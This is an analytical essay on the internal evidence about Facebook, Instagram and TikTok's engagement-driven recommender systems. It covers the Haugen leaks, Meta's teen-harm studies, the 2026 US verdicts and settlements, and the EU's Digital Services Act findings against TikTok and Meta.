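### What publishers and parties learned

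In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain. One of BuzzFeed's posts, a list of things that almost all white people are supposedly guilty of saying, had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed had trouble getting people to see its pieces on animals and self-care. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

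BuzzFeed had a grievance, since its traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year. But in November of that year, a Facebook researcher checked the claim and found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The same held across 13 other popular publishers and domains. This is a correlation, and provocative articles might attract both clicks and abuse under any ranking. The researcher worried that under this system, publishers who chose to provoke people would earn more than publishers who didn't.

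In an April 2019 report, two Facebook researchers described complaints from political parties in several European countries. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and explicitly attributed the shift to the new algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers had heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

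These are the parties' own estimates, and blaming an algorithm is convenient for a politician who wants to excuse a nasty campaign. Still, a party gains little by exaggerating to Facebook how negative its own campaigning has become. Outside data is weak. Constella Intelligence, a firm that tracks digital risks, found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43%, but it measured them over the 15 months after the 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, when Spanish politics would have got angrier anyway.

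These reports describe Goodhart's law working through publishers and parties, an effect that an ordinary A/B test mostly misses.

In November 2019, a Facebook researcher wrote that shares, "angry" reactions and "haha" reactions were consistently much more common on low-quality civic news and on misinformation about politics, health and vaccines. "We are Responsible for Viral Content," a note from that December, pointed out that people who commented to express disgust didn't know the system would treat this as a meaningful interaction and show them more of the same. The note also reported that users had told Facebook what they wanted to see more of, and that the company had ignored them for "business reasons."

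### Testing the fixes

Facebook's data scientists proposed several remedies. In April 2019, one suggested limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Later, others focused on downstream MSI, a part of the formula that raised a post's score if the system predicted that other people would comment on it or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares. A rumour could therefore appear near the top of your feed partly because people you didn't know were likely to argue about it.

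In early tests, the team reduced this boost for civic and health content, and false content spread less. Facebook made the change for those categories in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed extending it to other subjects. She wrote in April 2020 that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

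MSI was a questionable metric because it rewarded the wrong posts. Any fix that stopped rewarding them would tend to lower MSI, so a rule against lowering it would block the fixes most likely to matter. In August 2021, Facebook announced it was expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of News Feed ranking, said that for sensitive subjects the downsides of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits.

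The New York Times had reported a similar conflict in November 2020, almost a year before Haugen's documents came out. Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that posts with a large audience were more likely to be rated bad. Engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would rate bad, and demoted those posts. In tests, people saw fewer of them but also opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker demotion, which left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce visits. Facebook approved that version.

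This experiment is about as direct a measurement of the gap between stated and revealed preferences as anyone has published. Users condemned certain posts but came back less when Facebook hid them. Nobody reported measuring whether the people who visited less were better off, and they might have been bored. Part of the gap is also between what people enjoy and what they think others ought to see, since users were judging whether posts were "bad for the world" rather than bad for themselves. The experiment does establish that Facebook knew how much the stronger version reduced visits and chose the weaker one.

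The "angry" reaction turned out to be cheaper to fix. Facebook had given all its emoji reactions five times the weight of a like in 2017, and Nieman Lab (2021) reports that an employee asked at the time whether this would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. The weight of "angry" then fell in steps, on which the accounts mostly agree:

- In 2018 Facebook cut it to four times a like, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. CBS News doesn't mention this step.
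- In 2019 staff proposed a further cut to the reactions, and the company dropped the plan at the last moment, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*.
- In January 2020 an employee recorded a reduction to 1.5. CBS News gives the earlier weight as five.
- In July 2020 staff settled on zero, after asking the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. CBS News dates the change to September, while Metz cites a staff post of 15 September that planned it for around 1 October.

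Facebook's ranking algorithm had rewarded angry reactions for about three years. After the company cut their weight to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and that their activity on Facebook didn't change.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that the fivefold weight applied to all the new emojis, including "love", although some press coverage made it sound as though Facebook had singled out anger for promotion. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". Both points are correct and are good evidence against the claim that anyone at Facebook set out to spread rage, but they don't show that the weight was harmless. "Angry" reactions were rare overall but common on the posts that worried Facebook's staff, so removing their weight could make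 those posts less prominent while leaving the rest of the feed mostly unchanged.

Facebook's other tools were sometimes too weak to compensate. When its systems classified a post as bad, they might cut its ranking score in half. Nieman Lab reports that a few posts had scores as high as a billion, so halving them still left the posts at the top of the feed. An employee commented, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

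### Carol, Karen and a user in India

Facebook's researchers also created test accounts to see where the recommendations would lead. The best known belonged to "Carol Smith", a fictional conservative mother in one of the Carolinas. The account followed a few verified or high-quality pages, including those of Fox News, Donald Trump and Melania Trump, then engaged only with what Facebook recommended. The reporter Ryan Mac dates the resulting report to July 2019 in WNYC Studios' *The Role Facebook Played in the Attack on the U.S. Capitol*.

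VICE's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon* quotes the timings from Haugen's complaint. The recommended pages had become polarizing within one day and included conspiracy content within two. In less than a week, Facebook recommended QAnon, the theory that Trump was secretly fighting a ring of elite child abusers. The Daily Beast's *Facebook Fed Its Own Researchers QAnon Garbage* puts QAnon at two days, but that seems to be the timing of the first conspiracy pages. CBS News' *Internal Facebook documents detail how misinformation spreads to users* reports that misleading or false content made up most of the account's feed by the second week.

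Within days, the liberal counterpart, "Karen Jones", began seeing memes about "Moscow Mitch", a name critics used for the Republican senator Mitch McConnell after he blocked bills on election security. On this evidence, her feed deteriorated less than the conservative account's, since rude nicknames for senators are a normal part of politics.

The account in India, the first of the three, also followed Facebook's recommendations. Recommended groups, pages, videos and posts filled its feed with violent images connected to the border fighting with Pakistan. The researcher running it wrote of having seen more images of dead people in three weeks than in an entire lifetime. Because of the fighting, some of these images would have appeared in any Indian feed that month. There was no comparison account on a chronological feed, so it is unknown how much the recommender contributed.

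Facebook replied that Carol was "one hypothetical user" and that the study had helped it decide to ban QAnon. The first point is a reasonable objection. A test account is a good way to check whether Facebook's suggestions can lead a user to a feed like Carol's, but one account per type can't show how many real conservatives ended up with that feed. An account that follows only Facebook's suggestions also has no friends' posts to dilute them.

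The dates make the second half harder to accept without qualification. An employee who left in late 2020 wrote in a farewell post that the company had known "for over a year now" that its recommendations could quickly lead people to conspiracy theories, and had only just banned groups like QAnon. Before the 2020 election, Facebook had also tried limiting each user to 100 group invitations a day. One QAnon member had sent more than 377,000 invitations in under five months. The company later removed the limit because groups were growing more slowly, according to an internal report that VICE quotes.

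### What Instagram asked teenagers

*Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a draft discussion paper from Harvard's Kennedy School, lists all 19 studies in the material on teenagers that Haugen's lawyers sent to the SEC. They vary enormously. One consisted of focus groups with 15 people, a five-day diary kept by ten and interviews with seven. Another surveyed about 100,000. Four of them produced most of the figures worth arguing about:

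| Study | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Teen mental health, October 2019 | 2,503 people online in the UK, plus focus groups in Los Angeles and London with teenagers who had reported problems such as depression | 82% of teens had had an emotional issue in the past month; most said Instagram's effect on mental health was positive |
| "Hard life moments", November 2019 | 22,410 users in six countries, aged 13 to over 65 | Instagram made body image worse for one in three teen girls who had trouble with it |
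| Negative social comparison, April 2020 | 36,000 teens in the US, UK and India | 37% of girls often or very often felt worse about their looks because of other people's posts |
| Appearance comparison, February 2021 | 50,590 people in ten countries | 48% of teen girls often or always compared their appearance with others'; 37% often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies or looks |

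Among teen girls who already felt bad about their bodies, 32% said that Instagram made them feel worse. The figure is often remembered as applying to all teen girls. Instagram's staff left out this condition when they wrote on a slide that "We make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls," and Haugen's lawyers repeated the sentence to the SEC.

The sample was also small. Michigan Public (2021), citing Facebook's annotations, reports that the figure, which many outlets rounded to 30%, came from 150 respondents out of a few thousand. If the 150 had been a random sample, the true share could still be between about 25% and 40% because of sampling error alone. Lifehacker Australia found that a figure on suicidal thoughts came from 16 teenagers.

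In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Facebook's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), accused the Journal of mischaracterizing the work, and on 29 September the company released two annotated slide decks. Facebook mainly argued that the same slide looked good for Instagram overall. PhoneArena's *Facebook fires back after statistics show Instagram is toxic to teens* quotes the company's argument that on every issue but body image, 11 of 12 in all, girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram made it better than worse. Those 11 issues included loneliness, anxiety and eating problems.

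Facebook was right about the denominator. But it also wrote in an annotation to one of the decks that the method was "not fit" to evaluate causal claims about social media and well-being. Facebook can't use that caveat to dismiss the one bad result and then present the other 11 as evidence that Instagram helps. If girls can't reliably judge an app's effect on their body image, their reports that it relieved their loneliness are unreliable too. Even if we trust the answers, Instagram could make things better for more girls than not and still make them worse for a sizeable minority.

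Independent researchers mostly criticized the method. The psychologist Candice Odgers told Michigan Public that decades of large, peer-reviewed studies on young people's media use had found few correlations with well-being, and summed them up as "mostly null." Facebook hadn't submitted its surveys for peer review or designed them to be nationally representative. The wording is also a problem, since a 14-year-old can't tell how often other people's Instagram posts make her feel worse about her appearance without knowing how she would have felt if she hadn't seen them.

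The criticism of small samples doesn't apply to the later surveys. In the 2020 and 2021 studies, researchers surveyed tens of thousands of people and asked the question of teen girls in general, not only those already struggling. The figure was 37% in both studies, which is higher than the famous 32% and better evidence. These figures still measure what girls believe about Instagram's effect on them, so they can't establish that Instagram caused lasting harm. I think they have value, though, because feeling bad often while using a product is itself part of welfare.

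Some of the studies examined the recommender more directly by linking survey answers to records of what each person had seen. In one from January 2021, researchers used the survey of about 100,000 people in nine countries, 15,000 of whom answered a second time. After adjusting for demographics, they found more negative comparison among people who had seen more fashion posts, selfies, polished celebrity content and posts with high like counts. Another found that topics associated with feeling worse about one's body made up about a quarter of what people saw on Instagram and a third of what teen girls saw. Teen girls saw five posts from top accounts for every one from a friend.

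Neither study establishes the direction of cause and effect, because a girl who already worries about her body may look for fashion posts. Looking for them is itself a hazard when the feed learns from behaviour. In a two-minute update on eating disorders, staff reported that people who sought out such content would be shown more of it over time. They gave no method, so it is hard to know how reliable the claim is.

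In July 2018, Facebook surveyed 20,000 American users and matched their answers to their activity over the previous month. It estimated that 3.1% had serious problems with sleep, work or relationships that they blamed on Facebook and found difficult to change. Among teenagers and young adults, the share was 4–6%.

### An experiment with like counts

Instagram ran one randomized experiment on the causes of social comparison, and Haugen's documents include its results. "Project Daisy" hid the like counts on other people's posts but let users see the counts on their own. Instagram tested this on 12% of its monthly users worldwide from mid-November to late December 2019, and ran a separate experiment with surveys before, during and after.

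People without the counts cared less about likes and compared their totals with others' less often, but negative social comparison overall fell by only 2%. Revenue fell by 1.0% (±0.9 points), and users liked and commented less. Some missed using the counts to decide what was worth looking at. The research team called the decision a judgement call but tentatively recommended launching in March 2020, citing the warm response from policymakers, journalists and academics as one reason to launch.

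Instagram launched the feature in May 2021, 14 months late, and left it off by default. Meta's own test of defaults showed that almost nobody turns such a setting on. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* concludes that the company chose a small measure that protected its business while appearing to address the problem. That may be too harsh, since the benefit was 2% and the drawbacks included annoying some users. But staff had also considered blocking the launch because it missed commercial targets, including revenue, so the decision wasn't purely about what users preferred.

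Because Instagram assigned people at random, this result can support a causal claim, unlike the surveys. Removing like counts, a much-criticized feature, changed social comparison only slightly, which suggests either that they weren't the main cause or that six weeks was too short to see the effect.

### "A curated selection"

Facebook's general reply to the leaks was that "a curated selection out of millions of documents" couldn't support fair conclusions about the company. The documents were certainly selected, since Haugen decided what to copy, her lawyers decided what to include in the complaints, and journalists decided what to quote. Even Cameron and colleagues, who set out to publish as much as possible, held back two parts of a series of notes on MSI because they contained sensitive information. Corporate researchers also look for problems to fix, so their reports would lean towards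 bad news even if Haugen had copied them at random.

The leaked documents can't establish that Facebook's research mostly found harm, because no one outside the company knows how many studies found benefits or found nothing. But one authentic document is enough to establish that Facebook's staff knew by April 2019 that political parties were blaming the algorithm for their negative campaigns. Facebook disputed how reporters had interpreted the documents, but its own releases and comments treated them as genuine.

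The leaks also allowed the company's public statements to be compared with its internal findings. In May 2021, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told reporters that the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small." Academic research partly supported him. But by then the company had surveyed tens of thousands of people and found that more than a third of teen girls often felt worse about their looks because of what they saw on the app. That September, Mosseri told the Journal that some of the issues might have a huge impact on the people affected even if they weren't widespread.

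Facebook also advertised that hate speech made up only 0.05% of the content people viewed, while its staff had estimated that the company deleted less than 5% of the hate speech people posted. Both numbers can be true, since the first measures views and the second measures removals, but a reader who saw only the first would probably assume that Facebook was removing most hate speech.

Facebook released only the two slide decks, though it could have answered the charge of selective quotation by publishing the rest of its research. Much of what has emerged since, including a study called Project Mercury, came from lawsuits.

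## Internal evidence obtained by courts and regulators

Frances Haugen could copy only what a Facebook employee could open on her computer, and only until she left in May 2021. Anyone suing the company can get much more through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents. Lawyers can ask for everything on a subject and question executives under oath. Families, school districts and states have used discovery to obtain research that Haugen never copied from Meta, the name Facebook's parent company adopted in October 2021. Many of them are also suing TikTok, Snap and YouTube's owner, Google.

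The public usually sees internal documents from lawsuits much later, if at all. Companies normally hand them over under a court order that keeps them confidential until a lawyer shows them to a jury or quotes them in a filing that the judge unseals. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in northern California now coordinates discovery for roughly 3,000 federal lawsuits, according to The Indian Express.

Lawyers quote the passages that help their clients, so documents from discovery are no more representative of a company's research than the ones Haugen disclosed. But Meta has the rest of the files and can show the jury what the plaintiffs left out if a case reaches trial.

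### Project Mercury

In 2020, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to find out what happens when people deactivate Facebook. They found that people who stopped using it for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others. The study, code-named Project Mercury, became public in November 2025, when a law firm representing school districts quoted it in a court filing. The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* describes the filing. *Lawsuit* (2025), an article in Legal Reader, dates the project's start to 2019 and reports that Meta also planned to study polarization and news consumption.

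Neither article gives the number of participants or the size of the improvement, and the underlying documents weren't public when the lawyers filed. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how much better people felt.

The plaintiffs say that Meta then called off the work, published nothing, and internally blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company. Such a narrative could have affected the result, because participants who had read for years that Facebook was bad for them might have expected to feel better without it, and reported feeling better for that reason. Drug researchers deal with such expectations by giving some patients a placebo, but people who give up Facebook for a week know they have done so. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, also points to expectations. He says Meta's researchers designed the study to overcome their effects, ran a pilot to see whether the design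 worked, and stopped when it didn't.

Stone also said the study had found only that "people who believed using Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped." Even if that is true, expectation is only one possible reason they felt better, because some of them may have been right that Facebook was bad for them. Dan, the invented user who watches four surplus items per session, would be more likely than Ruth both to believe that an app was bad for him and to benefit from a week off.

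Meta could have tried to separate the two explanations, for example by telling some participants that people often feel lonelier during a break, or by measuring something less open to suggestion, such as sleep. Stopping after a failed pilot is normal in research, and academic deactivation studies have the same problem with participants' expectations. But publishing neither the result nor the flaw is harder to defend.

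Meta's staff disagreed about the result. Carrier Management quotes one researcher who wrote, "The Nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison." Another employee brought up tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were harmful and kept quiet. *Lawsuit* quotes more of that message, in which the employee asks how it would look if Meta didn't publish bad results and they leaked.

The plaintiffs also accuse Meta of lying to Congress when it said it couldn't quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Project Mercury is weak support for that accusation because it studied Facebook rather than Instagram, and the passages quoted in the press describe "people" in general rather than teenage girls. People who stop using Facebook for a week lose messages, groups and adverts as well as the ranked feed, so even a flawless version of the study couldn't have isolated the effect of ranking.

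In the same filing, the plaintiffs also say Meta recognized that optimizing its products for teen engagement led it to serve teenagers more harmful content, and that it went ahead anyway. If the documents support this, they are direct evidence that Meta knew its proxy, engagement, diverged from users' welfare. But this is the plaintiffs' summary of the documents, and Stone said their allegations relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions." Meta also asked the court to strike the documents, though Stone said it objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal.

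### Prevalence and the user survey

Arturo Béjar was an engineering director at Facebook until 2015 and returned as a contractor from 2019 to 2021. On the day Haugen testified to the Senate, he emailed Zuckerberg survey data that he thought supported her. He says he never got a reply. In November 2023 he gave some of the figures to a Senate subcommittee. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* recounts that 51% of Instagram users had reported a bad or harmful experience in the previous week, and that one in eight of those aged 13 to 15 had reported unwanted sexual advances.

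Meta publishes a different kind of number, called prevalence, which is the estimated share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. In August 2026 Béjar testified in a trial brought by several states against Meta. According to UNN's *Whistleblower claimed that teenagers encountered harmful content hundreds of times more often* (2026), which relays a BBC report, he contrasted Meta's published figure of 0.01–0.02% for graphic or violent content with internal survey figures 100 to 400 times as high.

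This sounds as though Meta understated the problem at least a hundredfold. But prevalence counts views, while the survey counts people, and each person has many views. Suppose that 0.02% of views break the rules and that a user sees 2,000 items a week. If each view is independent of the others, the chance that she meets at least one violating item is:

$$1-(1-0.0002)^{2000}\approx 0.33$$

About 33% of users would therefore see something that breaks the rules every week, even though 99.98% of views were fine.

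Views on a personalized feed aren't independent, because the system shows people more of what they have already watched. Take 100 users who see 2,000 items each, or 200,000 views in total, of which 40 break the rules. The prevalence is 0.02% however those 40 views are distributed:

| Distribution of the 40 violating views | Users who see at least one | Violating views per exposed user |
|---|---|---|
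| At random | About 33 | Usually 1 |
| Evenly among four users | 4 | 10 |
| All to one user | 1 | 40 |

A user who sees dozens of nasty videos may well be in serious trouble, but Meta's prevalence metric would be the same if dozens of people had each seen one. Prevalence therefore can't detect when bad material is concentrated on a few people, which is the harm a recommender is most likely to cause by learning from behaviour.

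The calculation also shows that Béjar's ratio alone isn't evidence that Meta calculated prevalence incorrectly. If violating views were spread randomly across users, the share of users exposed would be about 1,650 times the prevalence. Béjar's ratio of 100 to 400 implies that between 1% and 8% of the people surveyed had seen such content, far below 33%. The gap may exist because violating views are concentrated on fewer people, because teenagers see fewer than 2,000 items a week, or because many don't notice or remember what they saw.

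The 0.01–0.02% figure is accurate but can be misleading. UNN's article mistakes it for the risk of teenagers encountering the content, and a parent would probably do the same. Meta had survey data that measured that risk much more directly, but Béjar testified that the company didn't publish them.

Each measure also leaves out a lot. Prevalence excludes everything that Meta's rules allow, such as an endless run of diet videos, and most of what happens in private messages, where a stranger might make a sexual advance. Because Meta writes the rules, prevalence would fall if it permitted some kinds of violent video that it now bans, even if teenagers saw exactly the same videos.

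The survey includes experiences that the rules don't cover, but it relies on users' memories and their own ideas of what is harmful. "A bad or harmful experience" could mean a threat or a rude comment. The answers don't show whether the recommender selected the item or a classmate sent it, and they leave out harm that users don't recognize.

Béjar told senators that Meta took down only 2% of the harmful posts that users reported. Meta may have enforced its rules badly, or most of the posts people found harmful may not have broken them. In the second case, the low removal rate would be consistent with a low prevalence of rule-breaking posts, and both figures would leave out most of what upset people.

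### Tools that few teenagers used

Trial documents show that few teenagers used the screen-time tools that companies often cite in response to complaints about compulsive use. In the first Los Angeles trial, lawyers cited an internal Meta document showing that 1.1% of teen users used the company's daily time limit, The Indian Express reports. In the states' trial, a document showed that 1.8% of teens used Instagram's "Take a Break" reminder, according to National Law Review (2026). The states confronted Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, with that figure because he had publicly promoted the feature.

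Uptake of an optional setting is a poor guide to what users want. As with hidden like counts, many more teenagers might have kept a time limit if it had been on by default. Some teenagers must also have known about the limit and not wanted it, but the 1.1% figure doesn't show how many there were, or how many others never opened the settings menu.

Uptake also doesn't measure whether a tool works for the people who use it. Project MYST, an unpublished Meta study, came closer to testing that. Meta and the University of Chicago surveyed 1,000 teenagers and their parents and found that common parental controls, including time limits and supervision, had little measurable effect on compulsive use. Hindustan Times reports that children who had been through events such as bullying or family instability were especially vulnerable. A survey can't rule out that parents imposed controls because their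 children were already using the apps compulsively, which would make the controls look less effective than they were. Mosseri testified that he remembered little about the study beyond its name, although court documents suggested he had approved it.

While offering these tools, Instagram planned to raise its target for daily use from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026, according to Hindustan Times, which cited a report on court filings. These figures are averages, and some users could spend longer on the app without regretting it. But a team trying to reach 46 minutes has a reason not to promote time limits very strongly.

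Evidence about TikTok's tools became public by accident. In October 2024, more than a dozen state attorneys general sued TikTok, and Kentucky's office blacked out confidential passages in its complaint. Reporters at Kentucky Public Radio found that they could still read the passages by copying and pasting them, and published the contents with NPR. A judge then sealed the complaint. TikTok called the publication irresponsible and said the complaint took outdated documents out of context.

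The hidden passages described a test of TikTok's 60-minute limit for teenagers, which prompts them to stop but lets them carry on. Average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, or 1.4%. The test is better evidence than Meta's uptake figures because it measured how much time teenagers spent on the app with the tool in place, and it means TikTok knew how little the limit did. TikTok had planned to judge the tool partly by whether media coverage of it improved public trust in the company.

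The complaint's most widely repeated claim, that an average user could become addicted to TikTok in under 35 minutes, warrants more caution. The state's lawyers based it on TikTok's finding that people form a habit after watching 260 videos, and they assumed that each video lasted eight seconds. At 30 seconds each, 260 videos would take more than two hours. "Addicted" was also the lawyers' word, and a habit of opening an app is much weaker than an addiction.

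### Verdicts and settlements

Several of the US cases reached an outcome in 2026. By early November, the main ones stood as follows:

| Case | Outcome | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M., Los Angeles | In March, a jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube | In June, a judge let the verdict stand; in July, Meta appealed |
| New Mexico, first phase | In March, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million | Meta said it would appeal |
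| New Mexico, second phase | In August, a judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million and change its apps | Meta said it would appeal |
| States' federal case, Oakland | In August, Meta settled for up to $17.1 billion | The judge approved the settlement within hours |
| S.J. and K.D.B., Los Angeles | By 2 November, all four companies had settled | The settlements ended the trial before opening statements |

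K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, said she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She blamed the apps for depression, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours. They found that both companies had designed and run their platforms negligently and had failed to warn users of the risks. The jury held Meta responsible for 70% of the harm and YouTube for 30%. Half of the $6 million in damages was compensation, and half was punishment for what the jury found to be "malice, oppression or fraud." TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

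Meta and Google asked the court to overturn the verdict, but a judge refused, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed the next month, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

*Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that the jury's central finding in the first New Mexico trial was that Meta had broken consumer protection law by misrepresenting how safe its apps were for young people. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the second phase without a jury and ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal claim that states have also used against tobacco and opioid companies. He compared the harm to children with pollution from a factory. Meta replied that there is no public right to a safe social media feed as there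 is to clean air or water, and that teenagers in New Mexico also use other companies' apps.

Biedscheid limited under-18s to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and restricted notifications. But his order applies only in New Mexico, and *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) notes that it gives Meta no deadline. He did not order changes to the recommender. According to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026), he repeatedly cited two legal obstacles to ordering changes to the algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay: the First Amendment, which protects speech, and Section 230, a 1996 law under which platforms generally aren't liable for what their users post.

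(In October, another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) describes that case, which concerned data privacy and the handling of hate speech rather than harm to teenagers.)

The states' settlement went further than Biedscheid had felt able to go. It requires Meta to let teenagers make a non-personalized feed their default. Meta must also hide like counts from them by default, limit them to a combined two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram (excluding private messages), and block most of both apps from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift the time limits, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026).

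Meta admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the guaranteed payments at $12 billion. Meta owes the remaining $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms, in which case its own limits on teenagers also tighten. The infinite scroll stays, and so does the personalized feed for any teenager who doesn't switch it off. Judging by how few teenagers use the other tools, most won't. The settlement therefore still relies on teenagers to change their own settings, an arrangement that had just embarrassed Mosseri in court.

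An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies, with access to raw data, staff and internal communications. This could produce much better evidence than a lawsuit, because the auditor can examine current data instead of relying on old emails. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that works on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Meta could also follow every term of the settlement while teenagers moved their late-night scrolling to another app, so a finding of compliance wouldn't show that they scroll less at night.

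The settlement ended the trial in its second week, the day after Mosseri testified and before Zuckerberg had been called. Head Topics' *Snap settles social media addiction trial days after Meta* notes that settling keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view. CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial* reports that in the next two test cases after Kaley's, the teenagers also settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district due for trial settled with every company.

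Morris, in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, cites Bloomberg's count of about 9,800 cases remaining in state and federal courts. Florida rejected the states' deal as too small, and its attorney general promised to take Meta to trial. Companies that settle each test case can avoid showing the public much more of their research.

### A verdict and a scientific finding

The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in harming one woman. California requires only nine of twelve jurors to agree on such a question, and this jury wasn't unanimous. The jury didn't have to determine how large Instagram's average effect on teenagers is or how much it varies, and the verdict doesn't show either. To study those questions, a scientist would want to compare many teenagers who use Instagram with many who don't.

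The companies have a reasonable case that the jury got even the narrower question wrong. They argued that Kaley's family history, learning disabilities, and troubles at home and school mattered more than the apps, and that she used the apps to escape those troubles. A Meta spokesperson said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. One former therapist did testify that Kaley's sense of self was closely tied to social media, and that what happened there could "make or break her mood." That testimony fits with the apps making her ill, but it also fits with an unhappy child caring a great deal about what people said to her online, and nobody can observe how she would have turned out without Instagram.

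Internal documents may have made that problem worse. Jurors heard that a Meta employee had described Instagram as "like a drug" and colleagues as "basically pushers." The remark is good evidence of what one employee thought, or perhaps joked about, but not of what caused Kaley's depression. Even so, jurors who heard it may have found it hard to give Meta the benefit of the doubt on causation.

Many researchers would add that large studies of young people's media use have mostly found small or no average effects, as the psychologist Candice Odgers argued after the 2021 leaks. This is a good reason not to treat the verdict as proof that social media caused a mental health crisis. It is a weaker defence in Kaley's own case, because a minority can be seriously harmed even when the average effect is close to zero.

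Plaintiffs have tried to avoid Section 230 by suing over design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll rather than the content of posts. Critics can reply that the two are hard to separate, because infinite scroll would not hook people if the content bored them. If the harm depends on which videos people see, a penalty for the design is partly a penalty for choosing and showing speech. Biedscheid left Meta's algorithm alone because of this concern. The Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom expects the Section 230 question to reach a federal appeals court, and possibly the Supreme Court. A win for the companies there could overturn verdicts like Kaley's without changing the evidence about their products.

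The New Mexico jury's finding of misrepresentation is easier to support from internal documents. Jurors can decide whether a company misled people by comparing what it said with what its staff had found, without estimating the feed's effect on anyone's mental health. Haugen's lawyers made the same comparison in their complaints to the SEC. But according to Huamani and Schuettler, the New Mexico jury also found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health, and that finding has all the difficulties of Kaley's case.

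These cases may also discourage companies from doing research. Meta ran Project Mercury and Project MYST voluntarily, and lawyers then used both against it. A cautious executive could decide that it is safer not to run such studies, and then there would be no results for lawyers to obtain through discovery.

### The European Commission and TikTok

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can obtain a platform's internal documents without suing it. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), very large platforms must assess the risks their services create, including those from recommender systems, and take effective steps to reduce them. The Commission can demand information to check whether they have done so, and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

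On 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the Digital Services Act (DSA). The Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalized recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It said TikTok had ignored important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also judged TikTok's time-management tools too easy to dismiss, which fits the 1.5-minute effect in the Kentucky complaint.

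The Commission used TikTok's internal data and documents, its risk reports, published research and interviews with experts on behavioural addiction. But it published only a summary, so outsiders can't check how strongly the internal data support its conclusions. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless," and that its parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in revenue in 2025. At that revenue, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion.

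In July the Commission made similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram, and asked Meta to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". *Press-Release Governance* (2026), published on the legal site Verfassungsblog, called the legal basis for the findings contestable and argued that the announcement was better understood as strategic and symbolic. The DSA requires platforms to manage risks and doesn't ban infinite scroll, so the Commission has to show that the companies' assessments and safeguards were inadequate.

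On 6 November the European Commission challenged TikTok's recommender itself, warning in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* of "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* reports that TikTok's algorithm puts more weight on viewing time than on users' explicit requests to see less of something. A user who presses "not interested" on diet videos but lingers on the next one can therefore still get more. The Commission suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal altogether. That would remove one of the main proxies the feed relies on, and the Commission hasn't published evidence of how users would fare without it.

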